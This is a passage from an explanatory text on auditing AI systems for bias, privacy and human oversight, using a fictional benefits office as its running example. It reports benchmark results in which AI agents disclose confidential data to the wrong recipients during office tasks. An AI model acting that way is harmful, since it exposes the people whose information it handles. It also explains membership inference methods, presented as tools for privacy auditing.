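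With very large samples, the four-fifths rule can miss gaps that affect many people, while a significance test can flag differences too small to matter. An employer who selected 50,000 of 100,000 men and 41,000 of 100,000 women would pass the rule with a ratio of 0.82, although 9,000 fewer women were selected. A significance test would catch that gap. But if the benefits office pooled five years of claims, a test would also detect a wrongful refusal rate of 5.2% in B against 5% in A, a difference of about three people a month. Reporting the gap with its margin of error and the number of people affected is more useful than either result alone.

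The rule is also weak when most people succeed. If the system wrongly refused 5% of eligible people in A and 20% in B, eligible people in B would be four times as likely to be wrongly refused. But 95% of eligible people in A and 80% in B would still get a recommendation to pay, and the ratio of 0.84 would pass.

### Looking for the cause

If a gap remains after these tests, the auditor can read the files of the people the system got wrong to see what they have in common. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 20% of eligible people who work for cash and have no payslips, and 3% of everyone else, whichever group they belong to. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B work for cash, the wrongful refusal rates are 4.7% in A and 9.8% in B. The system treats people with the same papers alike, so the gap comes entirely from how it handles missing payslips, which are more common in B. The office could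 close much of the gap by accepting bank statements instead.

A system can still be unfair if the gap disappears when auditors compare only people with the same kind of income. The type of income would explain the gap but not justify it, because the eligible cash workers are still entitled to their money.

Another possible cause is that the system reacts to group membership itself, or to something that signals it, such as a name. An auditor can test for this by experiment.

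### Sending the same application twice

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice and changes only the detail that signals the applicant's group. Economists developed the method to study human employers. They sent out fictitious résumés that differed only in whether the applicant's name was common among Black or white Americans, then counted the replies.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did the same with 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job adverts. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering each of the 48,048 candidates a phone interview.

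The test uses only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, because the other pairs don't show a preference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the white-sounding name in 953 of them and the Black-sounding name in 443. Without a preference, the split should be about even, and chance would almost never produce one this uneven. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with human employers at 108 big American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

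None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Four showed no clear difference, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 points and 3.01 points (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), though the two smallest gaps are not significant after correction for testing 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed almost no gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku).

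Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers use to make models behave well overcorrected the old bias and has since become more balanced. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the explanation. They also asked for one-word answers and switched off reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, and most companies would not use the models this way. They rightly say that a preference for Black or female candidates is also unequal treatment. A provider can reverse the direction of the bias by replacing the model, so auditors can learn little about the new model from an old paired test.

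### Pain treatment and the noise floor

Doctors in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than white patients, so medical models could have learned to do the same. Young and Matthews (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, using fictional patients of four races and two sexes. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, while others signalled them only through the patient's name. They first tested four models on six cases of acute pain, such as kidney stones and a broken thigh bone, then tested 24 configurations of 17 models on those cases and 50 more written by clinicians.

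In the larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. In analyses of single models, the few differences that remained significant after correction favoured Black patients. Responses varied far more with the choice of model than with the patient. One configuration gave the white man the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%.

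The result for opioids is less reassuring than the one for pain ratings. The first study was too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it could have missed a serious bias. The researchers acknowledge this and report that they detected no difference, without claiming that none exists.

Young and Matthews also compared the differences between patients with a "noise floor", which is how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite another study in which an AI agent in a clinical setting changed its answer in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 benefit claims under two names each and gets different recommendations for 90. If running the same claims twice under one name gives 87 differences, noise could account for nearly all of the 90. To reduce the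 noise, Young and Matthews gave both versions of each case the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.

Audit results also depend on how the prompt signals a person's group. A single name may suggest age or social class as well as race, so Young and Matthews used two names for each group, though more would be better. They cite a study in which Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals for the same group could lead to opposite conclusions about bias. They also cite a study of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had about as large an effect as changing the names.

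Other medical audits have found bias. In one, the same two researchers found that changing the patient's gender changed the triage decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. They also cite an audit in which models moved patients to the wrong priority because of homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use, but not because of race, language or insurance. An auditor of the benefits system who changed only names would miss a bias against homeless claimants.

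A paired test would also miss the disadvantage to workers paid in cash, because their payslips are missing whichever name the test uses. Comparing real outcomes between groups would reveal that disadvantage but not whether names contributed to it. A bias audit of a language model therefore needs both tests.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 made New York the first city in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications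 and characteristics the tool will assess.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, or its rate of scoring above the median, and its impact ratio. The auditor must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so that Hispanic women, for example, have their own figures. Auditors cannot work for the employer or vendor, have a financial stake in either, or have helped to build the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

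Much is missing from the law:

- It sets no minimum impact ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that an employer need not act on a bad result.
- It covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability.
- It ignores whether the tool's judgements are right, so equal selection rates are the only kind of fairness it measures. A similar audit of the benefits system would report the ratio of 0.93 and never mention the 440 wrongful refusals.
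- Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's own example, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to such a group.
- The audit may pool data from many employers, so it may say little about the one that publishes it.
- Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless a different law requires it.

The law also applies only if the tool "substantially assists" the decision. The city defines this as relying on the tool alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

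### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may have broken the law, but they may also have had no automated hiring tool, decided that the law did not cover theirs, or sent notices by email. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

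Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. That might mean that the tools treat groups fairly, or that employers with bad results kept them private. Employers have a reason to, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fines are at most about $547,500 a year.

In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. But an audit like the city's example contains 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 4% chance of being that low, about 60% of audits would include at least one. The share of audits with any low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination unless the reader also knows the group sizes.

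They found other faults that make the reports hard to use. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. The audits that JetBlue, Pfizer and others published of tools from HireVue, a video-interview company, appeared to share some results. The law permits this pooling, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how many of the people in its audit had applied there.

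### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. Few people complain, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved, let alone that its audit was late. In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

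In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144 and judged the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

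The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. None of these violations has been proved. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published nothing.

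The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and get more technical help from the city's technology office. By Timko and Schmidt's account, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced the HireVue audits with shared results, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

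The department has since become more active, though not visibly on Local Law 144. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November survey of the department's work by the law firm WilmerHale, says the new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but names no case brought under it.

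Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions and required employers to tell employees when they use AI in those decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices, but employers can use evidence of bias testing to defend against a discrimination claim, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

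The consequences of a bad audit in New York therefore depend on ordinary discrimination law, on which federal and state policy are diverging. In April 2025 the federal government told its agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without intent. In December 2025 New York State wrote such claims into its statute, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer whose tool has unequal effects must show that the tool is relevant to the job, that the business needs it, and that no less discriminatory method would do. Publishing a low impact ratio may give rejected applicants evidence for such a claim, but an employer that decides the city's law doesn't cover its tool publishes no ratio.

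## Privacy: what a system can reveal and how an audit measures it

The benefits office has to record which group each claimant belongs to in order to compare groups A and B, so a bias audit adds to the sensitive data it holds. A privacy audit examines what happens to such data. Privacy can fail in at least four ways, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

| What the auditor checks | A failure at the benefits office | Metric |
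|---|---|---|
| Collection and storage | The office still has medical letters from a claim it closed nine years ago | Share of sampled records with no legal ground or past their deletion date |
| Leaks of training data | A stranger can tell that a neighbour's file was in the training data, and so that the neighbour claimed benefits | Share of training records that a test detects at a very low false positive rate |
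| Inference of private facts | The model works out from a remark about appointments that a claimant is pregnant | How much more often the model is right than a guess based on how common the fact is |
| Disclosure to the wrong party | An agent writes to an employer to confirm someone's hours and mentions the person's depression | Share of test tasks in which protected information reaches someone who should not have it |

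### Collection and storage

To check collection and storage, the auditor needs the office's paperwork more than the model. The auditor draws, say, 200 records at random and asks which legal ground the office relied on for each, why it collected the data and when it has to delete them. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lists six grounds, including consent and legal obligation. If 12 of the 200 records are past their deletion date, the office is keeping about 6% of its records too long, give or take 3 percentage points.

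The sample should include backups, test databases and the logs that the AI Act will require, since these also hold claimants' data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes seven states of information in an AI system, including collected, inferred and remembered, and each raises its own questions about legal basis and storage. The sample should therefore also include an agent's saved notes about a claimant. Models are harder to deal with, because deleting a file from the database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

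### Was this file in the training data?

Suppose the provider trained its rented model further on old benefit claims. A tester can use a membership inference test to guess whether a given record was in the training data. The test works because a model can usually predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. The tester scores how predictable the record is to the model and answers "yes" if the score is above a cutoff. Better tests also score the record with a reference model that wasn't trained on it, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

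Correctly identifying someone as part of this training data can itself do harm, because it reveals that they claimed benefits. The test also suits an audit, because the provider knows who is in the data and the auditor can therefore count the mistakes.

Average accuracy is a bad way to score such a test. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows why with two hypothetical tests. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes ten people in every 10,000 and the second is useless.

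The same problem appeared in a real test on an image classifier. The test was 60% accurate on an even mix of training images and new ones, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training images. Its accuracy came from recognising images that the model had not trained on. With the cutoff set so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of new images, the test detected no training images.

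One recommended measure is the share of training records that a test detects at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults and 1,000 of them have files in the training data. A test that detects 60% of those files with 40% false positives flags 600 of the right people and 39,600 others, so 1.5% of its flags are correct, compared with 1% for picking people at random. A test that detects only 2% of the files, with 0.1% false positives, flags 20 of the right people and 99 others, so about 17% of its flags are correct. The second test is more dangerous, even though its accuracy averaged over the two groups, people with files in the data and people without, is 51%, compared with 60% for the first.

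### Planted records

To count false positives fairly, an auditor needs records that resemble the training data but were not in it. Old claims make a poor comparison with new ones, because the forms and benefit rules have changed. Auditors therefore use canaries, which are fictional records written for the audit. They write a few thousand, add a random half to the training data and keep the other half out. Any systematic difference in how the finished model responds to the two halves must then come from the training. The idea goes back at least to *The Secret Sharer* (2018).

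Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, did this with 6,000 canaries while training a Google model on emails from the energy company Enron. They generated the canaries using a language model with its randomness increased, so the text was odd but mostly readable. The membership tests detected these canaries more easily than other kinds, including random strings and ordinary emails.

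That suits an auditor looking for the worst case, but a claimant with an ordinary file may be safer than the canaries suggest. Canaries also leave less room for other training data. In the main experiments, the researchers repeated each canary ten times, so canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails. They used this many to get clear results and suggest that a real product might use fewer.

They also tested whether a company could avoid the risk by keeping its model private and releasing only artificial emails written by the model. This reduced the leak considerably, but they could still detect canaries from the artificial emails alone. If the provider wanted to share artificial benefit claims with other developers, the auditor would have to test those too.

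Canaries have to be added to the data before training. The benefits office's auditor could ask the provider to plant some in its own training data, but could not add any to the web text that the developer of the underlying model had already used.

### Differential privacy and the floor on ε

Some developers give a mathematical guarantee as well. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a system outputs. Take two sets of training data that are identical except that one of them includes a certain claimant's file. A training method is differentially private if, for any set of possible results,

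P(result, with the file) ≤ e^ε × P(result, without the file) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values meaning more privacy. An ε of 0 would mean that the file makes no difference at all, and an ε of 1 allows any result to become at most 2.7 times as likely. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often far below one in a million. To achieve this, developers limit how far any single record can shift the model at each training step and then add random noise. The noise costs accuracy, often most for small groups.

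An auditor can test the guarantee with canaries. Let the "result" in the formula be that the membership test answers "yes". The probability of a "yes" with the file is the detection rate, and without it is the false positive rate, so

detections ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ

Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((detections − δ) / false positives)

If the test detects 2% of the planted records with 0.1% false positives, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(20), which is about 3. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) similarly derives a second lower bound from the test's "no" answers, and the auditor reports the higher of the two.

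The 2% and 0.1% are estimates. With 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 outside it, they correspond to 60 detections and 3 false positives, and chance could easily have produced 8 false positives instead of 3. Allowing for this at 95% confidence lowers the floor on ε from 3 to about 1.7. With ten times as many canaries and the same rates, the floor would be about 2.6. Without this allowance, a single lucky guess can imply an infinite ε, as in a test described in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) that had one correct detection and no false positives.

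If the provider claims an ε of 1 and the audit's lower bound is 1.7, the claim is very probably false, perhaps because of a bug in the training code. *Debugging Differential Privacy* uses an audit in this way to show that an algorithm with a published guarantee is flawed.

A low floor, by contrast, shows only that this test failed to find a leak, as *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) points out. A proof gives a ceiling on ε and an audit gives a floor, and the true value lies between them. *UniAud* (2025) compares the two for models with a proven ε of 4, for which earlier audits had found floors of about 1.3 from the models' outputs alone and about 2.2 with access to their internals. Some audits with more powerful tests find floors much closer to the ceiling, and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023)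 concludes from such results that the proven ceilings are nearly exact.

The number of canaries also limits what an audit can find. If a test got all 6,000 canaries right, the 95% floor would still be only about 6.7, so the audit could not refute a claim that ε is 8 even if the model had no protection at all. Ten times as many canaries would raise the limit by only 2.3. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) shows that the highest floor an audit can report grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, so auditing weak guarantees takes an enormous number of trials.

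### Is any value of ε safe?

There is no agreed safe value of ε, so an auditor who finds a floor of 3 still has to judge whether it is acceptable. *The Secret Sharer* gives 1 as the typical setting for strong privacy, but that is a convention among researchers. Two systems with the same ε may also protect different things. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained from the start with an ε of at most 2. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not one person. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The standard rule multiplies ε by the number of copies, so the ε for all seven together could be as high as 14, which guarantees almost nothing.

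Defenders of ε can reply that it has a concrete meaning once someone translates it. The table shows the most that each value of ε allows, ignoring δ.

| ε | Most records a test can detect at 0.1% false positives | A 1% suspicion that someone's file was used can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 97% |

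An office could decide that nobody should be able to raise a 1% suspicion about a person above 7%, which gives an ε of 2 per person. Someone has to choose that limit, just as someone has to choose the acceptable wrongful refusal rate, and having to choose doesn't make either measure meaningless.

Mitchell and colleagues prefer a different number, μ (mu). A guarantee of μ means that telling whether a record was used is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, a single measurement came from. A μ of 1.35 allows a test to detect up to 75% of the records used at a 25% false positive rate, or about 4% at 0.1%. μ describes the test at every cutoff, often more accurately than ε does, but it doesn't determine how much leakage is too much.

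Auditors can also use ε without deciding what value is safe, to check a provider's claim or to see whether a new version of the model leaks more than the old one. This seems to be its most solid use. The objection rules out a certificate marked "ε = 3, passed" that omits the unit protected and the person who chose the limit.

### Membership tests on large language models

Large language models are harder to test than small ones because their training usually includes each document only once, among trillions of words. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that the attacks perform poorly because a single document may have little effect on the model, and because texts inside and outside the training data are often so alike that they are hard to tell apart.

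Some researchers had reported much better results, but their comparisons were flawed. They typically used older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members, so a test could do well by recognising recent vocabulary. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six such datasets with a simple word-counting program that did not use the model, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

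*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public, after matching the two sets for quality, date and wording where possible. The best average AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the sets, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, so an auditor who chooses comparison texts carelessly could get a very misleading result.

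Better tests exist, but they take a lot of computation. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known tests. Under normal training conditions, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained the model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

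The most careful experiment so far removed the problem of comparison texts altogether. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a late stage of the training of the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 50 billion tokens. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair went in. The official model had trained on the same data without the planted documents, so it was an almost perfect reference, and no outsider would normally have one. These are the results for new documents that the model saw once:

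- Without a reference model, the best test reached an AUC of 0.566.
- With the near-perfect reference, the AUC was 0.767, but the test detected only 3.8% of the planted documents at 1% false positives and 0.19% at 0.1%.
- If 0.2% of the documents someone checks were in the training data, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

Repetition made documents easier to detect. The test detected 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, at a 1% false positive rate, though this rests on only about 100 pairs. Short posts from question-and-answer websites were also easier to detect. When the testers set a separate cutoff for each kind of text, the test detected 52% of these posts after a single exposure. Groups of documents are easier still. With the near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time.

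Banaei and colleagues also tried a version of the test that adjusts for noise in each document's score. It detected 2.94% of the documents at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 0.19% for the plain version. Ignoring sampling error, the formula for ε gives floors of 3.4 and 0.6 from these figures for the same model. Both floors are far too low, because the model had no differential privacy. An auditor who ran only the plain test might have called it fairly private.

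A person who suspects that a company trained a model on their file can prove very little with such tests. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that the accuser would need to know how often the test wrongly flags similar texts that were not used in training, and usually has no proper sample of those texts. Training on similar texts can also badly mislead the test. In the OLMo experiment, training on many similar scientific papers made unseen papers more predictable, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the added effect of training on a particular paper itself. The provider's own records are much better evidence, if an auditor can get them.

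The benefits system is still at risk, because its provider trains on far less data than the developer of a general model. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted fictional biographies, book passages and other texts in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters, repeating some up to 256 times. They found that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data, so a model remembers a password that appears once in a small collection better than one that appears once in a large collection. A claimant whose letters appear eight times among 30,000 benefit files is at much greater risk than someone mentioned once on a web page in a general model's training data.

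Developers also publish a memorisation rate, the share of tested training passages that a model reproduces. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) from Google found no personal information in the passages its models reproduced. Google could not detect any memorisation in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, but found some in every Gemma version trained without it. This protection lowered VaultGemma's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of similar size.

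Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between memorisation rates and the success of membership tests, so the auditor should measure both. The auditor should also ask about the rented model separately. If the provider applied differential privacy only when it trained on the benefit claims, the guarantee doesn't cover personal data that the rented model had already absorbed.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

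A model can also reveal something about a person who was never in its training data. If a claimant writes that she has stopped lifting boxes and has a hospital appointment every fortnight, a model may infer that she is pregnant. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits what the model learns from one person's record, and this inference relies on general knowledge about pregnancy. Wei and colleagues studied a related problem by planting chat histories with made-up usernames in their training data, after even small models had indirectly revealed the personas behind such chats in early experiments.

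To measure inference, an auditor needs people who have agreed to state the private fact, and texts by them that don't mention it. Suppose 50 of 500 volunteers have a certain illness. As with benefit refusals, accuracy is a poor guide, since always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. Counting how many of the 50 the model identifies at a low false positive rate is more useful. If it flags 15 of them and 5 of the other 450, 75% of its flags are correct, compared with 10% if it picked people at random. The auditor should also check whether the office's system ever writes such a guess into a claimant's file, where a caseworker might treat it as a fact.

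### Agents that tell the wrong person

An agent can breach privacy with information it is entitled to read. Researchers judge such breaches by contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to reach a physician but not a bank's loan officer. The benefits office needs a claimant's medical letters to decide some claims, but the claimant's employer should not see them.

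*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a model combined with the software that runs it, on 936 office tasks that used fictional data and programs such as email, calendars and shared documents. For each task, the researchers specified which facts must not reach which people, based on privacy laws and on judgements shared by three characters, all played by a language model, with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. A second language model then checked the agent's actions for forbidden disclosures. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate and included a confidential background check.

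The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Agents leaked data even though each completed more than 93% of its tasks. The surrounding software also affected the rate, with GPT-6 Astra leaking in 36.9% of tasks in one framework and 45.0% in another. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. They seem to protect data that look secret but not facts that are sensitive only because of who is asking.

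These rates overstate how often agents leak in everyday work, because the researchers wrote the instructions to tempt agents into sharing too much and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. The figures are better for comparing agents than for predicting how many of the benefits office's letters would contain a leak. *CI-Work* (2026), an earlier test with older models, found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of its cases. As far as its description shows, it did not select cases for earlier leaks. Its agents leaked more when they wrote to someone's superiors than when they wrote to subordinates.

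Guo and colleagues also ran every task five times. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once rose from 32.5% in one run to 46.0% across all five. If leaks occurred at random across tasks, the share would have risen to about 86%, so most of the leaks must come from the same tasks each time. An auditor should therefore be able to find most of the problems with a few repeated runs on the right kinds of task.

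For the benefits office, the auditor could write 300 fictional claims that each contain one fact the employer must not learn, have the agent write to the employer about each claim, and count the letters that mention the fact. An agent that sends blank letters would pass this test, so the auditor also has to report how many letters served their purpose. Reading only the letters would miss some leaks, because *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that data can escape at any step of an agent's work. The agent might paste a diagnosis into a query to an outside search service while drafting a discreet letter. The survey also found that every test it covered examined only one place where agents can leak, such as a database or the agent's memory. The auditor therefore needs the complete log of what the agent sent and to whom. The log will contain the same private data,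 and so will any monitoring figures that the office computes from it. *Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) shows how to protect such figures by adding noise.

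## What it takes for people to be in control of an AI system

The office could have a caseworker approve each letter before it goes out, to stop an agent from telling an employer about a claimant's depression. The EU AI Act and the American memo M-25-21 apply the same idea to decisions by requiring human oversight of systems like the one at the benefits office. But a caseworker can approve every letter and every refusal without influencing any of them.

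### The overseer, the claimant and the user

At least three kinds of people can lose control to an AI system, and they lose it in different ways.

The overseer is the caseworker who signs the decision. Caseworkers lose control when their signature doesn't affect the outcome. The claimant is the person the decision is about, who may never use the system. Claimants need to be able to find out what the office decided and why, correct errors such as a misread payslip, and reach someone who can change the result.

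The user relies on the system's advice to make their own choice. Suppose the office also runs a public chatbot that tells people whether it is worth applying. If the chatbot wrongly discourages someone who works for cash, that person never files a claim, so there is no decision for a caseworker to check or anyone to appeal. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes testing whether scholars who write with AI understood what the system produced and endorse it as their own. The same test works for other users.

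One person can have two of these roles. A caseworker uses the system's recommendation as advice and also oversees the system, and these roles can conflict when the office sets tight deadlines. An auditor should still check each role separately, because an office can have an excellent appeals process even if its caseworkers approve recommendations without reviewing them.

### Meaningful human control

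The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had defined it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on them. It has to do so reliably, so the test is what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits system might similarly refuse the right people by relying on how untidy their files are, because ineligible claimants tend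 to send untidy files. An auditor can check for this by tidying a file and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits office would have the same problem if the provider's engineers knew that the system handles missing payslips badly, while the caseworkers who sign the refusals believed that it reads everything.

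The two conditions don't require a person at every decision. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists can be under meaningful control if the city gives it a separate lane. Similarly, the office could let the system pay simple claims without review, provided that a manager understands its limits and keeps other claims away from it. Control also doesn't guarantee good results. If, to save money, a minister knowingly buys a system that refuses people with irregular incomes, the system is under control but treats people badly.

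The account doesn't specify whose reasons count. The caseworker may want to finish the queue and the minister to cut spending, while the purpose of the benefit is to support people who qualify. Reasons may also fail to settle a case. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that this makes both conditions harder to meet. When the law is vague about what counts as living together, for example, there may be good reasons both to pay and to refuse. If the system gives only one answer, the caseworker can't tell that there was a choice to make. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* adds that the concept still lacks explicit guidelines for practice. The concept seems more useful for finding out who is responsible for a system than for measuring how well anyone oversees it.

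### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the person in the chair. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective only if four things are true:

- The overseer has causal power, meaning that they can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is what they call a "pseudo-option". So is a "pay" box that a caseworker can tick but that a nightly software update resets to "refuse".
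- The overseer has epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the case, the system and the available actions to see a risk and know how to reduce it. A caseworker who sees the recommendation but not the payslips lacks this.
- The overseer has self-control, and can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- The overseer has fitting intentions and actually wants to reduce the risk. Someone who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions and still fail this one.

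The first three are also common conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, an office that hides the payslips from its caseworkers cannot fairly blame them for mistakes in the decisions they sign. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less informed and less connected to the outcome than those who had one.

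How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave it vague. That is reasonable for a definition, but an auditor who uses it has to decide, for example, how much a caseworker needs to know about a benefit claim.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the one before.

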